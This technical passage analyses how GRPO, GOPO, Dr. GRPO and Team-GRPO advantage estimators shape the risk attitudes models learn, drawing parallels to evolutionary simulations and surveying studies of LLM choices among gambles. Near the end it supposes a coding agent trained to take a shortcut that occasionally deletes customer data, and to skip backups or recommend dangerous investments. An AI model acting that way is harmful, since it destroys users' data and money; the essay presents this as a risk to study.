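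The dependence, however, comes from the spread, not the mean. Yu's Dr. GRPO runs kept the group mean, the brevity penalty and λ = 0.3, so short failures still counted as gains in the training step. But without any filter, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH rose from 0.512 to 0.675, while under GRPO it fell to zero. These are single runs, but Wang's agents also avoided collapse when only the division was removed. GRPO changes how much brevity counts relative to correctness, whether or not anyone treats the mean as a dividing line between gains and losses.

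Dr. GRPO applies the length penalty at the size the designer set, but that size can still be poorly chosen. With λ = 0.3, an 85-character guess earns 0.25 more reward than a 512-character failure. If reasoning takes 512 characters and succeeds less than 25% of the time, Dr. GRPO will also favor the guess.

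## Ranking answers against each other

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of a group's rewards but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so an answer far ahead of the rest still gets a larger advantage than one slightly ahead. Ranking the answers keeps only their order. Training can then favor an option that usually wins by a little over one that sometimes wins by a lot, and whether it favors a gamble can depend on the other answers' rewards.

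### GOPO

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, propose Group Ordinal Policy Optimization. It sorts the G answers to a question by reward and gives the answer in place k an advantage of

2 − 4 × (k − 1)/(G − 1).

GOPO gives the best answer an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly between them. The four answers with rewards of 3, 9, 11 and 17 get −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, compared with −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 under GRPO. If the top reward rises from 17 to 1,000, GOPO's advantages stay the same. GRPO's become −0.59, −0.57, −0.57 and 1.73, so the three lower answers get almost the same advantage.

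No program can check whether a summary or a chat reply is good, so engineers use a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from pairs in which one answer was preferred. Its scores show which of two answers is better more reliably than they show how much better it is. Choi and colleagues therefore treat the gaps between scores as mostly noise and argue for using only their order.

The gaps between scores can carry information, though. *HumorGen* (2026), which trains models to write jokes, initially kept ordinary standardized scores because ranks don't show how strongly one joke is preferred to another. Its ratings were heavily skewed, with some jokes far ahead of the rest, and ranking removed that skew.

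Choi and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization, chat and instruction following, using groups of eight answers. For the first two tasks, GPT-5 compared answers from models trained with GOPO and GRPO for the same number of steps. For the largest model, GPT-5 chose GOPO's summaries in 52% to 61% of comparisons and its chat replies in 46% to 59%, depending on the training step and the randomness of the sampling. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

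Some of that speed may not come from ranking. In groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, so GOPO's updates tend to be larger. Choi and colleagues point this out and found that GOPO moved the model away from its starting point faster. A fairer test would give both methods advantages of the same average size.

GOPO's formula can also be written in terms of wins and losses. The answer in place k has lost to k − 1 others and beaten G − k, so its advantage is

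2 × (share of the other answers it beats − share it loses to).

If the software breaks ties at random, an option's average advantage depends only on how often it beats the other options and how often it loses to them. Larger groups make the estimate less noisy but don't recover the size of the reward differences.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, prove a similar result for evolution strategies, which sample many candidate solutions, rank them by score and move toward the best. When the scores are noisy, the average update weights each candidate by the weight its rank gets on average. For example, if the method keeps only the top 10 candidates, a candidate's weight depends on its chance of finishing in the top 10, and its average score matters only because it affects that chance.

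### GRPO with two answers

With groups of two, ordinary GRPO already uses only which answer scored higher. Each reward is half the gap from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the better answer gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or by 1,000. If the rewards tie, both answers get 0. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, conclude that the two-answer version maximizes the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, even when the same answer can earn different rewards.

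Ranking answers against each other changes nothing important on tasks marked right or wrong, because winning more often is the same as being right more often. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 on such tasks, using 12.5% of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time.

With more than two possible rewards, the option that wins more often can have the lower average reward. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 1, while option B gives 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. B averages 1.2, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. For a language model, A might be a consistent way of writing a summary, and B a more ambitious way that usually turns out worse but sometimes much better.

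If the policy chooses only between A and B, pairs of the same option have no net effect on average, and A beats B in most mixed pairs. Training with groups of two therefore ends with the policy always choosing A, whatever mixture it starts from. Without the division by the standard deviation, each advantage would be half the gap between the two rewards, and training would favor B.

GOPO favors A at every group size, but GRPO shifts back toward B, the option with the higher average reward, as groups grow. Vojnovic and Yun show that in very large groups, GRPO's objective becomes the average reward divided by a fixed standard deviation, which favors B. With groups of eight from a policy that uses both options equally often, GRPO favors the two almost equally. If the policy rarely uses B, most groups that contain B have one B and seven A's. The lone B's advantage has the largest possible size,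 √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. It is positive if B's reward is 3 and negative if the reward is 0. Training then favors A again, because B's reward is 0 more often than 3.

### Gambling when behind

So far we have compared A and B only with each other. Now suppose we use GRPO's formula for two answers to compare each with an answer that comes from another source and always gets a fixed reward.

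| The other answer earns | Average advantage of A | Average advantage of B | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | A |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | B |

When the other answer earns 0.5, A always beats it and B beats it only 40% of the time. When the other answer earns 2, only B can beat it. The agent learns to choose the safe option when that is enough to win and the risky one when it isn't. This meets the test for genuine dependence because A and B give the same rewards in both rows. Without the division, training would favor B in both rows, because B's average reward is 1.2 and A's is 1.

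The agent counts every reward above its comparison point as +1 and every reward below it as −1, so it has no loss aversion. Someone whose choices fit Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates would make the same two choices with reference points of 0.5 and 2, but ranking can lead to much more reckless gambling. Suppose B's chance of yielding 3 falls to 5%, making its average reward only 0.15. The person would then take A even with a reference point of 2, because getting 0 is worse than getting 1. The agent would still choose B, because it counts 0 and 1 as equal losses.

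This requires options whose results vary. If every answer has a fixed reward, the one with the higher reward always ranks above the one with the lower reward, whatever else is in the group. The group can still change how strongly training favors the higher-ranked answer. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives the example of two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.6. Their GRPO advantages differ by 2 when they are the whole group, and by about 0.9 when answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 join them.

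Designers can keep the comparison fixed by scoring each answer on the share of a fixed model's answers it beats. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes rewards of this kind, which an engineer can estimate once from a stored set of answers. Replacing the stored answers with better or worse ones could change whether training favors A or B.

The choice of comparison answers often doesn't change which policy has the highest win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that it never does under the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score and makes its chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores. An answer with a higher score therefore does better against any opponent. A and B don't fit the model, because A does better against an answer that earns 0.5 and B does better against one that earns 2.

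A mixture of answers may not fit the model even when the individual answers do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which one of three answers is best both by score and by win rate, but a policy can use it only if it also uses a second answer twice as often. That mixture has the highest average score available, but always using the third answer gives a higher chance of winning. Like B, the mixture gives a good result a third of the time.

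### When the comparison group is the policy itself

In ordinary GRPO and GOPO training, the other answers come from the policy being trained. An agent can rank below its own other answers for a while, but training also makes the higher-ranked answers more likely.

Suppose a third option, C, always earns 2, and the policy mostly chooses C. B does better against C than A does, so if A and B start equally likely, training reduces A's probability faster. But C always beats A and beats B 60% of the time, so the policy eventually always chooses C. If C instead always earns 0.5, training favors A over both B and C. As the policy shifts toward A, the comparison reward rises to 1, and B still wins only 40% of the time.

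In both cases, the final policy always picks one option with a fixed reward and no longer chooses between gambling and playing safe. All its answers therefore tie, and every advantage is 0. The dependence on other rewards affected how the policy changed during training more than it affected the final policy.

Training doesn't always settle like this. Consider three options:

- X always pays 3.
- Y pays 6 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 2.
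- Z pays 5 with probability 0.55 and otherwise 1.

X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 67% of the time, and Z beats X 55% of the time. When the policy mostly uses one option, ranking favors the option that beats it, so the comparison point keeps changing and no single option is stable. Training on average reward would favor Y, whose average reward is 3.6.

### Rewards that depend on the other answers

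Subtracting the group mean leaves the objective unchanged as long as each answer's reward doesn't depend on the other answers in the group. Some newer rewards deliberately break this condition. For example, designers may give a bonus to answers that differ from the others in their group, to keep the model's answers varied.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens then. Their main results use Dr. GRPO's advantage, which for answer 1 is, up to a constant factor, its own reward minus the average reward of the other G − 1 answers. The expected update follows in three steps:

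1. The first part of the advantage, answer 1's own reward, makes answer 1 more likely if it earns more.
2. The second part would average to zero if the other rewards didn't depend on answer 1. When they do, any increase that answer 1 causes in their total lowers its advantage by 1/(G − 1) of that increase.
3. The update therefore counts an answer's effect on its own reward with weight 1 and its effect on the others' total reward with weight −1/(G − 1).

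To increase the group's average reward, the second weight should be +1, because a point for another answer raises the average as much as a point for this one. With the negative weight, training favors answers that lower the rewards of the rest. Each answer is in effect scored by its reward minus the average reward of the others. These scores always add up to zero, so one answer can gain only at the expense of the rest, which is why Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament.

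The effect is clearest with two answers and a bonus for being different. If the answers differ, both get the same bonus, which raises the mean by that amount. Subtracting the mean then removes the bonus, so the model gets no encouragement to vary its answers. With larger groups some of the bonus survives, but always less than half its proper weight (a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight).

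### Matching the spread of human opinion

The main experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries. Gao and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter model to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. If 60% of people there chose one answer and 40% the other, a well-trained model should choose them in the same proportions.

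The reward for an answer was twice the share of people who gave it, minus the share of the other answers in the group that were the same. If the model gives the majority answer with probability m, the two terms work as follows:

- With a baseline that doesn't depend on the group, each answer pays its own penalty for repetition. The majority answer earns 1.2 − m on average and the minority answer 0.8 − (1 − m). These are equal at m = 0.7, so training stops there.
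- The full objective also counts the penalty that a repeated answer imposes on the others, which doubles the weight on repetition. Then 1.2 − 2m equals 0.8 − 2(1 − m) at m = 0.6, the human share.
- Subtracting the group mean reduces the weight on repetition instead. In groups of four it is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and training stops at m = 0.8. In groups of two it is 0, and the model always gives the majority answer.

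The table compares these results with the errors Gao and colleagues measured on 510 new questions after 200 training steps. The error is the squared distance between the model's answer probabilities and the human shares. Before training, it was 0.20.

| Training method | Majority answer in the 60/40 example | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean subtracted, groups of two | 100% | 0.49 |
| Group mean subtracted, groups of four | 80% | 0.18 |
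| Group mean subtracted, groups of eight | 73% | 0.18 |
| Baseline independent of the group | 70% | 0.13 |
| Corrected method, groups of two | 60% | 0.08 |

With groups of two, training more than doubled the error. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's answers agreed. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference, with an error of 0.51 in groups of two and 0.21 in groups of four.

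Across 13 combinations of method and group size, the predicted and measured probabilities of the model's most common answer also had a correlation of 0.995. This agreement is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

This is the one case where the baseline alone changes the objective. The rewards are the same in every row, and the first four rows differ only in baseline and group size. Replacing the group mean with an independent baseline produces a different policy, so the choice of comparison passes the test. The comparison matters because the amount subtracted depends on the answer itself, through its effect on the others' rewards, and not because of any kink or curve. The result is closer to rivalry than to loss aversion, since adding a constant to every reward would still change nothing and no reward level separates gains from losses.

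### Team-GRPO

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with its contribution to the group. Its advantage is

(total reward of the group) − G/(G − 1) × (total reward of the group without this answer).

The software recalculates the second total without the answer. That total can't depend on the answer, so it is a valid baseline, and the update follows the group's average reward. When rewards come from comparing answers in pairs, the calculation needs no new comparisons. In a group of two, removing one answer leaves the other with nothing to be compared with, so the method uses an estimated baseline instead.

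A designer could sometimes get the same result by raising the weight on diversity. In the survey task, tripling the penalty works for groups of four, and multiplying it by 7/3 works for groups of eight. No multiplier works for groups of two, because the penalty has no effect there. Gao and colleagues show that no multiplier gives exactly the right update at any group size when the reward is an answer's quality times its difference from the rest.

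They tested a reward of that last kind on NoveltyBench, which asks for ten answers to each open-ended prompt and counts how many are really different. With groups of two, the average fell from 4.33 before training to 2.65 when they subtracted the group mean, and rose to 4.56 with Team-GRPO. When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with the group mean subtracted answered 23 seven times out of ten, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Raising the weight on diversity made the group-mean model's answers even more alike. But its single answers were better, scoring 9.04 on quality compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO, so someone who wants only one answer might prefer it.

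Team-GRPO would be a poor choice when the designer wants answers to compete. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer by how strongly a preference model favors it over the rest of its group. One answer's win is another's loss, so the group's total score is fixed, no policy can raise it, and Team-GRPO's expected update would be zero. Subtracting the group mean gives a useful update because training then favors answers that beat the others.

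GOPO is a method of this kind. On average, an answer beats half of the others in its group, so GOPO's advantage is four times the gap between an answer's win rate and the group's average. Dr. GRPO would compute that gap as its advantage if the reward were the win rate.

### Selection in small populations

Gao and colleagues compare their tournament with natural selection in a finite population. If the population stays the same size, one animal can leave more offspring only if others leave fewer, so its success depends on how well the others do. Biologists have studied whether this leads animals to evolve a particular attitude toward risk.

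Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated animals that each face one gamble in their lives. Each animal inherits a number χ between 0 and 1. It receives a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise nothing, so the average payoff is always 1, and a higher χ is safer. Animals with larger payoffs leave more offspring, and occasional mutations change χ. If selection favored neither safety nor risk, the average χ over many runs would be 0.5. With 100 animals, it reached 0.694 after 950 generations. With 5,000 or 10,000 animals, there was little or no preference for safety.

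Group size mattered more than total population size. When Hintze and colleagues divided 16,384 animals into 128 groups of 128, safer strategies evolved even when half of each group migrated in every generation. They suggest that human risk aversion may have originated in groups of about 150, although a model with one gamble per lifetime can show only that this is possible.

Selection can favor a safe payoff over a risky one with the same average. Suppose that in a population of two, one animal always gets 10, the other gets 5 or 15 with equal probability, and each leaves offspring in proportion to its share of the total. The safe animal's share is 10/15 when the risky animal gets 5 and 10/25 when it gets 15, which averages 53.3%. The risky animal's payoff is also part of the total, so a win increases its share by less than a loss reduces it. The disadvantage is smaller in a population with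 one risky animal and ten safe ones, where the risky animal's expected share is 8.9%, only slightly below an equal share of 9.1%.

The effect comes from dividing by the total. If we instead subtract the other animal's payoff, as the tournament does, the gambler is 5 behind half the time and 5 ahead the other half, which averages to zero and favors neither animal. So whether competition for a fixed number of places produces a risk attitude depends on how payoffs turn into offspring.

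*Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* (Kolodny and Stern, 2017) compared several ways of turning payoffs into offspring. Each simulation started with equal numbers of safe animals, which got 10, and gamblers, which got 5 or 15, and ran until only one type remained. When offspring were proportional to payoffs, the safe type won in 53% to 56% of simulations. Its advantage was about the same for populations from 10 to 1,000.

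That seems to contradict Hintze and colleagues, but the two simulations measured different things. In a larger population, selection for safety is weaker in each generation, but one type takes longer to replace the other, so selection has more time to act. Hintze and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of generations and kept adding mutations, which probably overwhelmed the weak selection in their larger populations. Kolodny and Stern attribute the disagreement only to small differences in the dynamics.

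The effect was much stronger in simulations where rank decided who could reproduce. Only animals above a cutoff left offspring, and how far above it they finished made no difference. With payoffs of 5, 10 and 15, neither safe animals nor gamblers had an advantage when the top half reproduced. When only the top 10% did, nearly all the parents were gamblers that had won. When the top 75% did, every safe animal reproduced and some gamblers did not. Moving the cutoff reversed the risk attitude that evolved, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

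The choice between A and B works the same way. In a population split equally between them, 20% of animals get 3, 50% get 1 and 30% get 0. B becomes more common if fewer than 40% can reproduce, and A does if more than 40% can. A strict cutoff is like comparing the options with an answer that earns 2, and a lenient one with an answer that earns 0.5.

When the top half reproduces, the type that wins more than half of its contests almost always takes over, even if both types have the same average payoff and the gamblers' payoffs have the same variance as before. A gamble that usually yields slightly more than the safe option but occasionally much less therefore spreads, while one that usually yields slightly less but occasionally much more dies out. GRPO made the same two errors, favoring gambles with rare large losses and rejecting those with rare large wins.

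Other simulations have also produced both risk aversion and risk seeking. *Pay-off scarcity causes evolution of risk-aversion and extreme altruism* describes populations in which most animals have never received any payoff. Any payoff puts an animal ahead of its neighbors, and a larger one gives no further advantage, so strategies evolve to avoid getting nothing, even if that lowers their average payoff. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, increasing the number of competing types in a finite population produced a preference for risk, possibly because a safe payoff is less likely to be the highest when there are more rivals.

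## What trained language models do when offered gambles

A trained language model answers without a group or a baseline, so a training device can affect its choices only through its weights. Several research teams have offered gambles to trained models, but most compared models that differed in many ways, including their training data, rewards and prompts. This makes it hard to attribute any difference in behavior to a reward baseline, advantage normalization or group ranking.

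### Risk attitudes before and after post-training

Training on a large body of text produces a base language model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, usually by having it imitate good answers and often by reinforcement learning as well. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were base models, two were their instruction-tuned versions, and one specialized in mathematics. The sixth was a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate R1's answers.

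Each model took a 13-question test that financial planners use. One question offers a choice between $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. Riskier answers score higher, and a total of 23 to 28 counts as average. The models also chose one lottery from each of thousands of pairs. Wang and colleagues fitted ten kinds of utility function to each model's choices and checked how often the best one predicted choices left out of the fitting.

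| Model | Score, neutral prompt | Score, cautious role | Score, aggressive role | Lottery choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 73.7% |
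| Llama distilled from R1 | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 60.1% |

With a neutral prompt, the instruction-tuned models scored only 2 and 4 points lower than their base versions. But they scored 27 to 29 points higher when playing an aggressive investor than when playing a cautious one. Instruction tuning thus made these models more predictable and better at playing a role, but it barely changed their default attitude to risk.

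Prospect theory was not the best fit for any of the six models. This is weak evidence against a reference point, because every lottery paid a positive amount and the fitted reference point was 0. The choices therefore could not reveal a kink between gains and losses.

Wang and colleagues describe the last two models as aligned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and conclude that no standard utility function fits such models well. That label is misleading for the distilled model, because DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO but the Llama model was only trained to imitate R1's answers, and that step used no advantages. The models also received different prompts and could write at most 50 tokens. This leaves little room for the distilled model, which normally reasons before it answers, so its erratic choices may come from the test format.

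Training data are a simpler explanation for many changes in risk attitude. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned the model Mistral 7B on data about harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty or all three. The model mostly described itself as risk-neutral before this training, but as risk-averse 98% of the time after training on all three kinds of data. It also put less money into a gamble with an even chance of doubling or losing the stake, and instructions to love risk did not fully undo the change. Someone who saw only the finished model could explain its caution equally well by loss-averse advantages or by training to avoid harm.

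A designer can also train a chosen risk attitude directly. Wang and colleagues used a utility function to pick the preferred lottery in each pair, then trained the models on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers and computes no group advantages. One of their targets was prospect theory's value function with a reference point of 500. On new lotteries, the models agreed with the target's choices 85% to 93% of the time. The ceiling was about 95% because the target's choices were partly random. This suggests that training data alone could give a model a reference point. However, Wang and colleagues didn't retrain with a different reference point, so some of the agreement may come from preferences that don't involve one.

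### One model, six estimates

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the default risk attitudes of twelve models. Each question described two portfolios by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, and the model replied with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster assumed that the model values a portfolio at

μ − β × (μ² + σ²),

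where a positive β means risk aversion. For the seven open models, they could estimate β from the internal scores that determine the probability of each reply. For the other five, they asked each question many times.

Every model was risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30%. For a model with β = 0.0031, the portfolios are worth 5.6 and 6.9, so it prefers the riskier one. For a model with β = 0.0114, they are worth 4.4 and −1.4, so it prefers the safer one.

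The study can't show whether post-training, or any one part of it, produced these defaults, because it did not include the models' base versions. It also measures only risk attitude, because the formula has no reference point that could move.

Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen values of β. The training adjusted the weights to bring the gap between the model's internal scores for the two replies closer to the gap that the target utility implied. It used no sampled rewards, baseline or group. The table shows the results on portfolios not seen in training, alongside the results of changing only the prompt.

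| Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.0091 |
| Same question in different sentences | 0.0058 |
| Options in a compact list | 0.00015 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 0.0050 |
| Fine-tuned toward 0.0045 | 0.00456 |
| Fine-tuned toward 0.0001 | 0.000087 |

Fine-tuning came close to both targets. Buchanan and Foster say that both lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their printed standard errors put both slightly outside. Yet listing the same portfolios more compactly made the original model almost as indifferent to risk as the second round of fine-tuning did. Other models varied less with the wording, and Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three versions. A researcher who uses different prompts to compare two models could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of training.

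Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, changed the odds of a model choosing one original portfolio over the other. Based on their average scores, the odds changed by about 17% for Llama 3.1 8B and about fifteenfold for Gemma 4. Position bias is a more likely cause than GRPO, although the effect resembles GRPO's dependence on the other answers in a group. Many of the models favored one of two identical portfolios because of its position in the list, and the models with the strongest position bias tended to be those whose choices changed most when the third portfolio was added.

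### Gains, losses and mathematical reasoning

Framing a gamble as a gain in one prompt and a loss in another comes closer to the test for reference dependence. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people, with versions worded as gains and as losses. They report that conversational models were highly sensitive to this framing and reasoning models were not. People were less sensitive than the conversational models.

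Their measure doesn't isolate a reference point, though. It counts a model as consistent if the model chooses an option in the gain version as often as it rejects that option in the loss version. This makes sense for an agent that maximizes average payoff, because turning every gain into an equal loss reverses which option is better. But prospect theory also predicts a reversal, from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses. An agent with the full human pattern could therefore get a perfect score, while an agent that always avoids risk and has no reference point could get a poor one.

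The clearest result is that reasoning models choose much as an agent that maximizes the average payoff would. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that agent's choices, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Pairs of related open models showed a similar contrast, which Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik attribute to training for mathematical reasoning. A model that has learned to calculate can work out a gamble's average payoff and choose accordingly.

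DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation. This makes R1 a natural place to check whether that division regularly leads models to accept small risks of large losses or reject small chances of large gains. R1's nearly risk-neutral choices aren't strong evidence against such an effect, though, because much of its training used answers marked right or wrong, and on those the division doesn't favor any risk attitude.

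Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik also tested open models after three successive stages of post-training (imitation of good answers, DPO and reinforcement learning). They found no systematic effect from DPO or reinforcement learning, and suspect that imitation causes most of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of reinforcement learning, but it covers only a few gambles, and each stage changes the data as well as the method.

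Their results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found the choices of a mathematics model and a distilled reasoning model hard to predict. The results may differ because one study allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens and the other allowed only 50.

### Choosing $18 over $21

The studies above describe each gamble to the model in full. A model can also learn what options are worth from past results listed in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) uses this setup to test whether models learn how much an option pays or only how it compares with the option offered alongside it.

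Five experiments on people were adapted for language models, with slot machines as the options. In the learning phase, machines appeared in fixed pairs or groups of three. The model chose one, and the payoffs of all the machines in that pair or group were added to the history in its prompt. In the transfer phase, the model chose between machines from different groups and saw no further payoffs.

In one task, for example, a machine that paid about $18 always appeared with a worse one, and a machine that paid about $21 always appeared with a better one. When the two are later offered together, a learner that remembers payoffs will choose the $21 machine, while one that remembers only which machine was usually the better of its pair will choose the $18 machine.

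Hayes and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, with 30 runs for every combination of task, model and prompt. One prompt listed the payoffs, and the other also compared them explicitly. In the task with the $18 machine, a perfect chooser would pick the machine with the better record against the one it was originally paired with 62.5% of the time. The models did so 72.1% of the time with the plain list and 92.6% of the time with the comparisons. With the comparisons, every model except GPT-4 strongly preferred the $18 machine to one that paid $33. In a smaller version with only two pairs, GPT-4 chose $21 over $18 once in 57 runs.

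Across the five tasks, adding comparisons raised accuracy in the learning phase from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it in the transfer phase from 77.1% to 73.4%. Knowing which machine in each pair is better is enough while the pairs stay the same, but it misleads the model once they change. The bias was significant in two of the tasks with the plain list and in four with the comparisons.

Hayes and colleagues also fitted a learning rule that mixes a payoff's place in the full range of payoffs with its place among the payoffs of that round. The weight on its place within the round averaged 0.11 with the plain list and 0.26 with the comparisons, so the models did not entirely discard absolute payoffs.

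This comes close to reference dependence, because pairing a machine with a different one affects how the model values it without changing its payout. A stricter experiment would pair the $18 machine with a better one and check whether the model stopped choosing the $18 machine.

All four models came out before DeepSeek published GRPO, although their bias also resembles what GOPO or GRPO with two answers would produce, since both reward an answer for winning and ignore the margin. Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma 7B, a base model with no post-training. It picked the machine with the better record 61% of the time with the plain list, slightly below the ideal 62.5%, and 91% of the time with the comparisons. They call this a robust bias, but it appeared only when the prompt drew attention to the comparisons. The bias doesn't require reinforcement learning, and a habit learned from human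 text and brought out by the wording is enough to explain it.

Instructions can also remove most of the bias. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of two models by the same researchers, found that the bias almost disappeared when the prompt told the model to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing. The full history was available to the models, but they apparently didn't add it up unless prompted. All these models are now old, so the size of the bias in current ones is uncertain.

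### Experiments that change only the estimator

To credit a choice between gambles to an advantage estimator, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same data and rewards, change only how the code computes the advantages, and then offer both models the same gambles. No study that does this has turned up. A few studies do change only the division by the standard deviation, but they measure something else:

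- Bereket and Leskovec measured calibration and found that the division made forecasts overconfident.
- Gao and colleagues measured how often a 9-billion-parameter model gave each answer when it earned a bonus for variety. In groups of four, their theory predicts that the most common answer's share will be 87.5% without the division and 68.6% with it. The model trained with the division reached 69.5%.
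- *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) measured how faithfully an 8-billion-parameter Llama model expressed its uncertainty. Removing the division raised the score by an average of 0.06.
- *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) measured the quality and variety of answers. Removing the division improved both when a reward model supplied noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

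The estimator alone can therefore change what a trained model writes, and the effect depends on the rewards. An experiment on gambles would need more than two reward values and outcomes that involve chance, such as the gamble that usually wins 1 and occasionally loses 200.

### How a training distortion could reach users

Suppose GRPO trains a coding agent to take a shortcut that usually saves a little time but occasionally deletes a customer's data. The habit stays in the weights after training, so the agent will keep taking the shortcut in similar jobs. It might also become more willing to take other risks, such as skipping a backup or recommending a dangerous investment.

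Evidence is mixed on how far such habits spread. Training Mistral on ethical questions changed its investment choices. When Wang and colleagues trained models on lotteries, the changes carried over to choices among four lotteries and to questions about financial risk, but answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life changed much less. Both cases involved training on a consistent set of examples, but a distortion from the division in advantage normalization may be weaker or less uniform across tasks.

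The habit might also appear only in the kind of task where the agent learned it. A model that takes reckless shortcuts in code may still calculate correctly when a user describes a bet with stated odds. Later training on examples that teach caution, for instance, can also overwrite the habit.

Even a habit that generalizes widely would usually be a risk attitude rather than a reference point. The agent never sees the group's mean or spread, so it can't learn to respond to them, but it could learn to respond to a clue about them. When training compared the safe option A and the risky option B with a fixed rival, it favored A against a weak rival and B against a strong one. If the prompt had named the rival each time, one model could have learned both responses. After training, it would still choose the safe option when the prompt named the weak rival and the risky one when it named the strong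 rival, even if the payoffs were the same.
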